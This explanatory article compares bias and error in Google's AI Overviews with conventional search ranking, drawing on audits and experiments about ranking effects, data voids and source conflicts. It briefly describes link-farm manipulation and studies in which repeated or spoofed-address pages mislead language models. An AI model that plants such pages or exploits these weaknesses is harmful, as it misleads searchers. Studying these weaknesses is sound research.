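# Bias and inaccuracy in Google's AI Overviews, compared with conventional search ranking

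## How Google ranks pages and writes an AI Overview

An AI Overview is a short written answer that Google Search places above its ranked results, the ordered list of web pages that conventional search returns. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate new text, writes the answer when someone searches, and Google attaches links to web pages as sources. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. By June 2026 they had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to a Google figure reported in EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*.

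Ranked search results and AI Overviews can both mislead. A ranked list may put a poor page first or favour one side of a dispute, but the searcher still chooses a page and can see who published it. An overview blends several pages into one text, so a mistake or slant in it may have come from the pages, the choice of pages or the model's writing. It is hard to tell which without knowing roughly how Google ranks pages and writes overviews.

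### Ranking pages

Google Search works in three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. In crawling, automated programs known as Googlebot discover web pages and download their text, images and video. In indexing, Google analyses this content, picks one version to represent each set of duplicates, and stores the result in a database called the Search index. Serving begins when somebody types a query. Google says its systems then sort through hundreds of billions of pages in a fraction of a second. Google does not take payment for crawling, indexing or ranking pages, and it sells advertisements separately.

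Google orders search results using many signals. Some concern relevance, meaning how well a page fits the query and the searcher's location and device. Others concern quality. Software cannot check the facts on hundreds of billions of pages, so Google relies on indirect signs of reliability, the best known being links from other well-regarded sites. It gives signs of a trustworthy source more weight on topics it calls "Your Money or Your Life", where bad information could damage someone's health, finances or safety. Google publicly describes these kinds of signals but not their exact weights, so outsiders usually cannot work out why one page ranked above another.

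### Writing an overview

Google describes how it produces AI Overviews in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), and its guides for website owners add some detail. Google first decides whether to show an overview at all. It says it shows one when the overview adds something to ordinary search and when it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". It tries to withhold overviews on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and sometimes on breaking news. It also tries to limit them in "data voids", its term for uncommon or nonsensical searches on which the web holds little good material. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) points out that Google publishes neither the criteria nor the thresholds for these decisions, so outsiders can only submit thousands of queries and count how many return an overview.

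The model may then turn one query into several. In its current guide for site owners, Google gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model generates related searches such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", and Google runs them at the same time. Google calls this query fan-out. Researchers can record the query they typed and the overview that came back, but they can't see the related searches the model generated.

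In the retrieval step, Google's core ranking systems fetch pages for the model to write from. They use the same Search index that supplies the ranked results, so faults in the ranking can pass into the overview. The pages available to overviews and to ranked results are no longer quite identical, though. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* (June 2026), Google announced a test of a switch that lets a site withdraw from AI answers without affecting its ordinary ranking.

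Xu and colleagues found that many websites cited in overviews did not appear anywhere on Google's first page of results for the same query. They concluded that Google selects overview sources by a mechanism separate from its ranking. They may be right, but fan-out alone could produce much the same pattern, because a page that ranks first for a fan-out search such as "best herbicides for lawns" may not appear in the results for the question the searcher typed.

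A customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, writes the text, working with the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. Google does not explain, in that paper or in the guides, what the model does when two retrieved pages contradict each other. Some overviews also come without retrieved pages. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined about 7,500 overviews and found 56 without any source. For a simple request, such as listing the letters of the alphabet, a system of this kind can use what the model learned in training.

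Finally, an AI Overview can include links, which Google describes as pages that support the information in the answer. The model may not have used all of these pages to write the answer. In an earlier guide, *AI features and your website*, Google says that its models identify more supporting pages while producing the response, so a link could lead to a page that the model matched to a sentence it had already written. Some answers have no links. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same searches in 2024 and 2025 for *The Rise of AI Search* and found references on 92% of AI answers on subjects other than Covid, a lower share than in Grossman and colleagues' sample from December 2025.

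### From the 2024 launch to Gemini 4

Google first showed AI Overviews in May 2023 as an experiment called the Search Generative Experience, and released the feature to American users under its present name a year later. It reached six more countries in August 2024 and more than a hundred in total by the end of October. In March 2025, Google said that more than a billion people used AI Overviews, and began testing a separate tab called AI Mode. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes the tab as replacing the ranked list with generated prose and letting the searcher ask follow-up questions. AI Mode went global in October 2025. In July 2026, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company had recently joined AI Overviews and AI Mode in "one seamless Search experience", and that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users.

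No single model now writes all overviews. Gemini 3 at first handled only the most difficult questions, then became the default worldwide in January 2026, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*. Google moved some overviews to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite over the summer, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *August 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026). Stein, who runs Google's search products, announced the newest model for Search worldwide on 12 November 2026 in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026). Stein expects it to improve fan-out and bring in a broader range of links, according to remarks quoted in Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026).

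Hydrogen's reach in AI Overviews is less certain than the announcement suggests. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search gets major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* that the model was live in AI Mode. The blogger Owen (2026) writes in *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches* that it is the default there and handles only the hardest questions in overviews. Either way, the three research teams above had collected their data by April 2026, so their figures describe older models. The figures also predate the changes to how links are displayed, which Budaraju (2026) announced for Google that May in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*.

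### How often overviews appear

The appearance rate is the share of sampled searches that show an AI Overview. Published figures for the United States vary widely.

| Searches in the sample | Collected | Appearance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 55,393 trending searches (Xu and colleagues) | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| 5,000 representative searches by real users (Grossman and colleagues) | December 2025 | 51.5% |
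| Fixed set of queries, run again after a year (Aral and colleagues) | 2025 | 67% (42% in 2024) |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of searches. Grossman and colleagues also found overviews on only 8.1% of the trending searches they tried, compared with 17.4% of keyword searches from Amazon shoppers and 94.6% of complex questions drawn from Reddit. Trending searches follow the day's events, and Google says overviews may not appear for current events.

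Questions are also more likely than other searches to bring up an overview. In Xu and colleagues' sample, they did so 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. Given the overall rate of 13.7%, these figures imply that only about 8% of the trending searches were questions, which largely explains the low total. Aral and colleagues found a similar pattern in the seven countries that already had overviews in 2024. In 2025, questions there triggered AI answers 74% of the time, statements 45%, and navigational searches, in which someone is looking for a particular website, 15%.

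Question wording explains only part of the gap between questions and other trending searches. Grossman and colleagues took 1,000 real questions and had a Gemini model rewrite each as keywords, so that "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call". Overviews appeared for 86.2% of the questions and 76.5% of the keyword versions, so wording alone made a difference of about ten percentage points in that test. The gap among trending searches is far wider, presumably in large part because people who write questions more often want an explanation than a website or a football score.

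Aral and colleagues repeated identical queries, so the rise they found from 42% to 67% must come from changes on Google's side, not from people typing longer questions. However, their set mixes several collections of queries and can't be assumed to match Google's everyday traffic. The best of the three estimates for everyday traffic is 51.5%, though it rests on two days of searches from a simulated phone in Newark, New Jersey. Some subjects, including politics and Covid, have their own rates, which have varied over time and between samples.

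How often searchers see a mistake depends on how often overviews appear, as well as how often they are wrong. If a tenth of overviews contained a mistake, searchers would see one in about 5% of searches at the rate Grossman and colleagues reported, and in just over 1% at the rate Xu and colleagues reported.

### Google's claims and three tests of an answer

Google bases its case for the quality of overviews on retrieval, saying that it built them to show information "backed up by top web results" and that they "generally don't 'hallucinate' in the ways that other LLM experiences might". Hallucinating here means presenting invented information as fact. For health and money queries, Google claims "an even higher bar" for reliable sources and says that many of these overviews advise readers to consult an expert or verify the information. Before launch, it tested the feature with its search quality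 rating programme and with deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers. It reports "major gains" in factuality since the first experiments but gives no figure.

In the same paper, Google acknowledges some limitations, mostly in the pages on AI Mode. It says that AI Mode may in rare cases state something false with confidence, and that both AI Mode and AI Overviews sometimes misinterpret a web page or miss its context. If most web content on a topic leans one way, an AI Mode answer may too. Google also warns that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may get different answers, as they may in ordinary search.

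The two main claims concern how an overview relates to its pages, so an overview that repeated a false statement from a page would satisfy both. Researchers therefore test three properties separately. Source credibility is a rating of how reliable a website or page is, whatever it says on the point at issue. Support, which researchers also call grounding, is whether the pages an overview cites contain its claim. Accuracy is whether the claim is true, judged against a known answer or an expert's criteria.

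Suppose a lake is 122 metres deep, but the national geological survey's web page misprints the depth as 212 metres. An overview that gives 212 metres and links to the survey is wrong, even though its source is credible and fully supports the answer. If the overview instead gives 122 metres, a figure the model picked up in training, and links to the same page, the answer is accurate but unsupported, and a reader who checks the link will probably conclude that the overview made a mistake. If it gives 122 metres and links to an angler's forum post with the right depth, the answer is accurate and supported, but most rating schemes would give the source a low score.

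Xu and colleagues split real AI Overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each with the cited pages. They found that whether the pages supported a claim was largely independent of how credible the sources were. If that holds generally, Google could link to more credible websites without much changing the number of unsupported claims.

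## Bias and error in conventional search ranking

Ranked results can mislead even when every page listed is accurate, because searchers read so few of them. Golebiewski and boyd (2018) report in *Data Voids* that fewer than 3% of Bing queries lead the searcher to open the second page of results. Clicks also fall with rank within the first page. If a search engine ranks a weak page first and a better one fifteenth, few searchers will see the better one.

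Searchers may have picked up this habit because it usually works. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the top result is nearly always right. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* suggests that people learn from these searches to trust high-ranked results, then also trust them on questions like "What is the best guitar brand?", which have no single right answer.

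### Ranking order and undecided voters

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran five experiments, published in 2015, to test how much the order of search results can change opinions. Epstein (2023) later reprinted the study in testimony to the US Senate. The first four experiments used a mock search engine with 30 real search results about Australia's 2010 election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. American volunteers who knew almost nothing about either candidate said how they would vote, searched for as long as they liked within a time limit, and then said again how they would vote.

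Every participant could open the same 30 pages. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard at the top and those most favourable to Abbott at the bottom, another group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. In three of these experiments the researchers also disguised the bias by moving one page that favoured the other candidate up to third or fourth place. The fifth experiment tested undecided voters during India's 2014 election, with three candidates and no control group.

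Epstein and Robertson's main measure, "vote manipulation power", is the percentage rise in the favoured candidate's support within the biased groups. If x people in those groups chose that candidate before searching and x′ did so afterwards, it equals (x′ − x)/x. This percentage is larger than the share of all participants who moved. The net gains in the table are calculated from the vote counts in the paper.

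| Participants | Vote manipulation power | Net gain, as a share of everyone shown a biased order | Showed no awareness of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups of 102 in San Diego | 36.7% to 63.3% | 16% to 28% | 75% to 100% |
| 2,100 Americans online | 37.1% | 19% | 91.4% |
| 2,150 undecided voters in India | 10.6% | 4% | 99.5% |

In the American online experiment, for example, votes for the favoured candidates rose from 701 of 1,400 before the search to 961 after it. This 37% increase raised their share of the vote from 50% to 69%.

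In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig objects that the measure adds together the shifts towards rival candidates, although anyone rigging a real election would push only one. In a two-way race this matters less than Zweig suggests, because the starting totals are added together too. But the objection does apply where Epstein and Robertson at one point mistakenly describe their measure as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. The measure is roughly double that proportion in an even two-way race and triple it in an even three-way one. Zweig puts the effect in India at 2% to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate.

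The paper's two most quoted numbers are weaker still. The first, from its summary, is that biased rankings can shift undecided voters by "20% or more". Zweig traces this to the Indian experiment, where the result rose from 10.6% to 19.8% after the researchers left out 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. Excluding people who moved the wrong way would raise the figure in any experiment. The second number, 80%, is for moderate Republicans in the American online sample. They were among the most responsive of many overlapping subgroups, and as Zweig points out, anyone who checks enough small groups will find an extreme one by chance.

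The basic effect of ranking order has held up better than these numbers. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) repeated the test and found a shift of 39.0%. The paper's three experiments involved 3,600 people in 39 countries. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* lists more than a dozen full or partial replications, several of them from Epstein's own research group. Nobody knows how long the change lasts. Epstein and Robertson conceded that it might wear off within hours. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports larger shifts after repeated exposure, but a larger shift does not necessarily last until polling day.

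Not everyone responds to biased rankings. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* notes that many voters don't use search engines to research candidates. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), some participants read only the results that agreed with them, regardless of how the researchers ordered the list.

The experiments are good evidence that the order of search results alone can shift the opinions of people who know little about a subject, and that the effect is much smaller when people already know the candidates. They used rankings sorted from one extreme to the other, so they measure what a rigged list could do. They don't show whether Google's own rankings are similarly skewed.

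### Popularity and stereotypes

Links from other sites, one of the best-known ranking signals, partly measure how much attention a page already has. A page with many links ranks high, so more people find it, and some of them link to it. A newer page of the same quality gets little of this traffic. The signal is useful because people often link to a page for its quality, but it is hard to tell how much of a page's popularity came from its rank.

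In *Shaping the web* (2007, first published in 2000), Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically favor some sites over others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They feared that this would narrow the web. Part of the problem then was incomplete indexing. The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality* cited an estimate of 800 million web pages, of which no leading search engine had indexed more than a fraction. Google's index is now far larger, so pages are probably more often obscure because they rank low than because they are missing from the index.

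*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that ranking outweighed familiarity when people chose among news results, which suggests that an unfamiliar site at the top can win readers from a famous one below it. Epstein and Robertson described a possible feedback loop in politics, in which high rankings win a candidate supporters, whose interest then lifts the rankings further. They built a mathematical model of this loop but called it highly conjectural.

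A ranking system that learns from popularity can reproduce prejudice. The best-known account is Safiya Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), which describes how Google searches for "black girls" once returned pornography among the top results. This could happen without anyone at Google intending it. If pornographic sites use a phrase heavily and many of the people who search for it click on them, both the page text and the clicks will raise those sites in the results.

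Golebiewski and boyd discuss a milder case, an image search for "CEO" that returns dozens of pictures of white men. They suggest three overlapping causes. Most chief executives in Western countries have been white men. Many people who run this search want a stock photograph for a presentation, and stock photo agencies mostly apply the label "CEO" to pictures of white men. Searchers then click mainly on those pictures, which reinforces their high ranking. Only the clicks are part of the ranking system, so a search engine could correct for them completely and still return skewed results. The explanation is plausible, but Golebiewski and boyd did not measure how much each cause contributes.

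The same thing can happen with suggested queries, which search engines draw from what earlier users typed. Few people start a query with "Jews are", and those who do are often hostile, so Bing's suggested endings were hostile too until Bing restricted them.

### Data voids and pages built to rank

A search engine can only rank pages that exist, and in a data void few of those pages are any good. Golebiewski coined the term while working on Bing. One harmless example in *Data Voids* is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. The first page of results for it was mostly machine-generated pages from weather and directory sites, of the kind that exist for every US town. Almost nobody was competing for the search, so anyone who wrote a new page about the town and did a little work to improve its ranking could probably have got it onto the first page.

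Breaking news can make such a place a target. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, also in Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were posting claims that tied the town and the gunman to Antifa, the left-wing protest movement, and they influenced the first page of results. Newsweek then ran a headline saying that Antifa was responsible "according to far-right media". Search engines cut the headline short, so searchers saw the accusation without the attribution.

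Other voids last for years because only one side uses a phrase. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote in a manifesto that a Google search for "black on white crime" had led him to a white supremacist group's website. A murderer's account of his own motives is poor evidence of what caused the crime, but Roof's fits Golebiewski and boyd's finding that hardly anyone outside white supremacist circles had used the phrase on a website. News coverage of the murders later brought better pages into the results, and white nationalists moved on to a new phrase.

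On busier topics, publishers compete for high positions. *The SEO effect* separates "white hat" techniques, which follow the search engines' guidelines, from "black hat" techniques, for which search engines may remove a site from the results. A classic black-hat method exploits PageRank, Google's original formula for judging a page by the links that point to it. Someone can create fake pages that all link to the page they want to promote, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Algorithms We Trust* explains. Pranksters used links in a similar way to make President George W. Bush's White House page the top result for "miserable failure". Planted pages have since appeared in AI Overviews as well.

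### Searching to check a false story

Teachers and technology companies often advise people to search online when they doubt a news story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested that advice in five experiments between 2019 and 2021. The researchers took popular articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets, usually within two or three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers rate them. Ordinary Americans then judged the same articles, with or without encouragement to search first.

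In the first experiment, with 3,006 participants, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative rise of 19%. In the next three experiments, each participant judged an article before and after searching. Belief in false articles rose by 7.1 points for new stories, by 6.6 points when new participants judged those same stories months later, and by 6.7 points for stories about Covid. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

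The fifth experiment found the largest effect, 10.7 points, and used a browser extension to record what Google returned. About 38% of people checking a false article saw at least one unreliable news site in their results, compared with 15% of those checking a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included many unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. That fits the idea of data voids, but the experiment did not assign search results at random. People who got poor results also tended to have weaker digital skills, which may have affected their judgement in other ways.

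Searches that repeated a false article's wording were more likely to return unreliable sites. About 9% of queries repeated the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that contained "famine" without "engineered" returned no unreliable sites, while 63% of those that included "engineered famine" returned at least one.

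In the fifth experiment, searching also raised belief in true articles by 15 points, more than it did for false ones. The gain was 23 points for true articles from low-quality outlets and 9 points for those from mainstream outlets. People probably treat any matching coverage as confirmation and give less thought to who published it. If so, whether advising people to search does more good than harm depends on how many of the stories they check are true. The experiments did not measure this, because participants did not choose their own stories.

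There is also some evidence against the finding. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched false videos about Covid and then searched online, and their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Aslett and colleagues found the opposite with Covid articles, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. Their five experiments were much larger and had consistent results, so they are the better guide to recent news stories. However, their fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false.

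### What Google shows to partisans

Robertson, who had run the 2015 experiments with Epstein, later led a study of what Google actually showed people around two American elections, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022). Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved their results pages, and the researchers also collected records of the sites the volunteers visited. *Nature* published the final version in 2023, with 275 participants from 2018 and 418 from 2020, according to Northeastern University.

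The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. They then compared strong Republicans with strong Democrats. The 2022 version gives these differences in average score:

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

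Google thus showed the two camps fairly similar news, but the news they chose to read differed more. Most of the small difference in what Google showed them came from their search terms and from their age and other personal characteristics. Unreliable news was rare, appearing on about 2% of the average participant's results pages in 2018 and 0.7% in 2020.

This is strong evidence that Google does not trap partisans in separate "filter bubbles", at least on desktop computers, the only devices in the study. It is weaker evidence that ranking is harmless, because Robertson and colleagues rated whole websites and so could not detect a false article on a generally reliable site. Campaigns to spread phrases like "black on white crime" also show that people do not always choose their search terms freely. The results do not conflict with the 2015 experiments, which tested extreme rankings that Google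 had never been shown to use.

Search may make a news site's audience more politically diverse. In *Search engine effects on news consumption*, readers who reached a news site through Google were more politically varied than those who came by other routes. Their political alignment, measured on a scale from 0 to 10, had an average variance of 3.59, compared with 2.92 for the other readers.

Search results can lean one way even when two groups of people see the same ones. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found that Google and DuckDuckGo favoured centrist and left-leaning sources, while Bing returned more right-leaning ones. The comparison between search engines is more informative than the direction of Google's lean, which depends on where the raters put the centre and which outlets cover a topic. Robertson and colleagues likewise warn that a zero on their own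 scores does not mean neutral.

*The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025), another recent audit, compared the first ten positions on several search engines. It found that sources of one political leaning, or of low credibility, did not consistently rank higher, with slight exceptions that included Google's results in the United Kingdom. The audit rated sources, so it does not show whether the pages themselves stereotyped the people they described.

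### Featured snippets

In January 2014, Google began placing a single answer, called a featured snippet, above the ranked results. Google's software copies the snippet from one web page and links to that page. That page then gets all the advantages of the top position, and the searcher may never reach the other results.

In 2017, one snippet repeated a false claim from its source page that Barack Obama was planning a coup. The following year, Google accepted that it had deserved the criticism and described another failure, in which a person who asked how the Romans told the time at night got a passage about sundials. That passage may have been accurate, but it didn't answer the question. In both cases, a reader could follow the link and find the copied words on the page. Google still shows snippets, sometimes alongside an AI Overview that disagrees with them.

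*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested how an answer box affects readers, using the same kind of biased election results as the 2015 experiments. About half of the 421 participants saw an answer box above the list. They opened clearly fewer results, an average of 3.35 compared with 4.25 for those without the box, or 21% fewer. Vote manipulation power was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, but this difference could be due to chance, so the experiment did not establish that the box changed more votes than the biased list did alone.

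## How a summary can copy, amplify or correct errors in its sources

An AI Overview based on several web pages can leave out a mistake found in only one of them. It can also repeat a mistake that most of them share, or introduce one that none of them contains. Errors can enter when Google retrieves the pages, when the model selects which to use and resolves conflicts between them, when it words the answer, or when Google attaches the links. Some of these errors come from ranking, and others arise only because a model writes a summary.

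### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose again that a lake is 122 metres deep. Three of the ten web pages that give its depth misprint it as 212 metres. Someone who opens one of the ten pages at random has a 30% chance of reading the wrong figure.

Suppose that an AI system draws three of the ten pages at random and gives the depth that appears on most of them. There are 120 possible draws. Two pages are wrong in 21 of them and all three are wrong in one, so the system gives the wrong depth in 22 draws, or 18%. Combining pages reduces the error here only because most of the ten pages are right.

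| Wrong pages out of ten | Reader opens one at random | System follows the majority of three | System follows the majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 18% | 8% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 70% | 82% | 92% |

With seven wrong pages, the same system does worse than the random reader. Drawing more pages makes the system more likely to give the more common answer, whether or not it is true.

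But search engines choose pages by rank, not at random. If the three misprints rank first and the system uses only the top three pages, it gives 212 metres every time. The ranking is then at fault, and a searcher who opens only the top result makes the same mistake, though one who goes on to the fourth will see that the pages disagree.

The model can introduce a new error when it writes the summary. If it misstates the depth in 5% of the cases it would otherwise have got right, the error rate with three wrong pages rises from 18% to about 22%.

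An overview also changes how many people see an error. If 1,000 people each open a random page, about 300 of them read the wrong depth. If they all read the same overview instead and it gets the depth wrong, all 1,000 read the wrong figure. Real overviews are less uniform than this. Grossman and colleagues found that AI answers varied more than ranked results between repeated searches, between devices and after small changes to the query, though differently worded overviews can still contain the same wrong number.

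### Which pages reach the model

Google uses its core ranking systems to retrieve pages for overviews, so a bad page that ranks well can reach the model for the same reason it reaches searchers. Query fan-out can make this ranking error better or worse. In the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searches for "engineered famine" often returned unreliable sites, while searches without "engineered" returned none. A fan-out search that dropped the loaded word might therefore find better pages, and one that kept it probably would not. People outside Google cannot see how often either happens.

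Plainly false pages may be fairly rare among the top results. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), a study largely by Google researchers, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues collected Google's top ten results for each of 458 queries and asked trained annotators how the pages differed. The pages agreed for 161 queries, gave different but compatible answers for 115, and reported conflicting opinions or research for another 115. For 62 queries, some of the pages were out of date. The annotators found misinformation for only five queries.

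Cattan and colleagues chose queries that were likely to produce disagreement, so these proportions do not describe everyday searches. The figure of five is probably too low. Annotators looked for pages that contradicted one another, so ten pages that repeated the same false claim would have counted as agreement.

Retrieval can also correct outdated information from a model's training. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on 144 questions about changing facts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 34.0% correctly from training alone and 64.6% with web search. Many of the questions were deliberately hard, and earlier researchers had refined some of them until leading models failed, so the remaining error rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary searches.

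To find where those errors arose, Hu and colleagues checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence for each question that Gemini 3.1 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered wrongly. They then gave the model that evidence alone, and afterwards the same evidence mixed with other pages. If the model succeeded the first time and failed the second, they attributed the error to distraction by the other pages. Distraction was the main problem, so on questions like these, better ranking would help less than better handling of the pages the search has already found.

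### Which pages the answer uses

A search system returns a title and a short extract for each page, and some models answer from the extracts without opening the pages. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested this with 225 facts that had changed since the models were trained. GPT-5.6 Luna, a lightweight OpenAI model, opened no page in 53.6% of cases when it used its own web search. In one of these cases, the researchers asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over in March, but the model received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing PayPal's own website.

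Walters and colleagues then gave seven model set-ups identical search results, always including a page with the right answer. Of the answers that models gave without opening a page, 6.4% were out of date, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Part of this gap may reflect the models themselves, because the least accurate one also opened the fewest pages. In a smaller but more convincing test, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page in the results, and none when the researchers put that page into its instructions. In all 14 failures, the right page was in the results but the model had opened no page, so the errors did not come from ranking.

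Google says its systems review specific information from the retrieved pages but does not say how much of each page the model receives. The amount could matter a good deal because an extract can omit context. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", Cattan and colleagues found search extracts with three different answers, 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that these were the years of different events in the company's history.

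*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how real overviews use their sources. The study used 11,000 real Google searches collected around 2018, with 1,000 from each of 11 topics. It compared AI Overviews with Google's ranked results and with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, run with and without web search. The researchers also ran the queries through the AI search engine Perplexity as a separate check.

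Overviews appeared for 57.8% of the queries and cited seven pages on average. The 100 sites that overviews cited most overlapped by 68% with the 100 most common sites in the ranked results. The overlap between overviews and GPT-4o-mini with search was only 24%. Social media and forums made up 8.5% of the overviews' citations and 13.4% of the ranked results.

In the third part of the study, the researchers examined how closely each answer matched the pages it cited. For 1,100 queries per system, they split the answers into single statements and used another language model to estimate how well each passage of a cited page supported each statement. A page's score came from its best-matching passages. The table shows, in percentage points, how far different kinds of pages scored above or below the average for pages cited in the same answer.

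| Kind of cited page | AI Overviews | GPT-4o-mini with search |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +5.4 | +2.6 |
| More than 800 words | +4.6 | +3.9 |
| Fewer than 200 words | −17.7 | −13.4 |
| Government | −3.5 | −4.2 |
| Negative in tone | −13.8 | −3.7 (could be chance) |
| Social media and forums | −22.1 | Almost none cited |

Both systems over-represented Wikipedia and long pages, but only Google had large shortfalls for social media and negative pages. Cited pages scored 44.7% on average in overviews, so a forum page that scored 22 points lower matched the text only about half as well as a typical source. An overview can therefore cite Reddit while containing little of what people wrote there.

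The length result is weaker than it looks because a long page has more passages, and so more chances to match a statement. When Huang and colleagues averaged over all passages in a smaller sample, the shortfall for short pages in overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1. The same flaw may have exaggerated the results for Wikipedia, whose articles tend to be long, and for forums, where posts are often short. A match also doesn't prove that the model took a statement from that page, because many facts on Wikipedia also appear elsewhere.

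If overviews do make little use of forum posts, Google may intend this. In 2024, 9to5Google quoted the company as saying it had limited user-generated content in responses that could offer misleading advice. This would correct errors in some answers but lose useful first-hand experience in others. The underuse of negative pages is more worrying, because a page that warns about a problem may be the one the reader most needs. In either case, the summary introduces the fault, if it is one, because Google had already found and cited these pages.

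### How models settle disagreements

When pages disagree, a ranked list leaves the searcher to choose between them, while in an overview the model has usually made that choice before anyone sees the answer. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early test of how models choose. They collected real web passages on contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave each model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", then recorded which side its answer took.

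The models tended to favour the passage that was more obviously relevant to the question. They favoured a passage substantially more often when it included an added sentence saying that the text was about that question. Scientific references and a confident tone made little difference or made the models favour a passage less often. But Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and dates, so the models could not use information about who published a passage or when.

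In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether the publisher affects which of two conflicting facts a model accepts. They attributed the facts to different kinds of source, and invented the people, organisations and other subjects so that the models could not rely on their training. The 13 open models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. This preference would often help a model reject a doubtful page.

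Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government's version. When the researchers showed a social media user's version twice and the government's once, all 13 models favoured the social media version, even though both copies named the same user and the second added no evidence. When a single copy named two different users as joint sources, the models mostly still favoured the government's version. The models were therefore responding much more to repeated text than to the number of people who vouched for it. Telling them to ignore repetition weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore their original preferences.

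Schuster and colleagues point out that people are also more likely to believe a statement they have seen before. The models they tested were older and had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, so the newest Gemini models may do better. But the result shows a weakness in any system that follows the majority, because the three wrong pages about the lake might all have copied one misprint. Removing duplicates from the index may not catch pages that reword the same mistake, including pages written by AI.

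Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models that do reason before answering. They always supplied the evidence needed for the right answer and varied the misleading pages around it. These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini:

| Misleading pages alongside the right evidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
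| The same kinds, plus old claims with new dates and invented claims | 43.1% |
| The same pages as in the previous row, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

A page that answers a slightly different question might, for example, give the US record when the user wants the world record. Such pages contain no false statements, and a ranking system could reasonably place them near the top, but here they did more damage than outdated pages did alone.

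The last two rows show that web addresses helped the model spot false pages. They helped partly because the researchers had given the false pages suspicious addresses, such as "totally-real-news.info". When Hu and colleagues swapped the addresses of true and false pages and left the text unchanged, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. Swapping the dates of current and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Models that rely this heavily on the address are likely to miss a false claim on a respectable site. Ranking also depends on signs of a site's reputation, so the model may well miss the same pages that the ranking missed.

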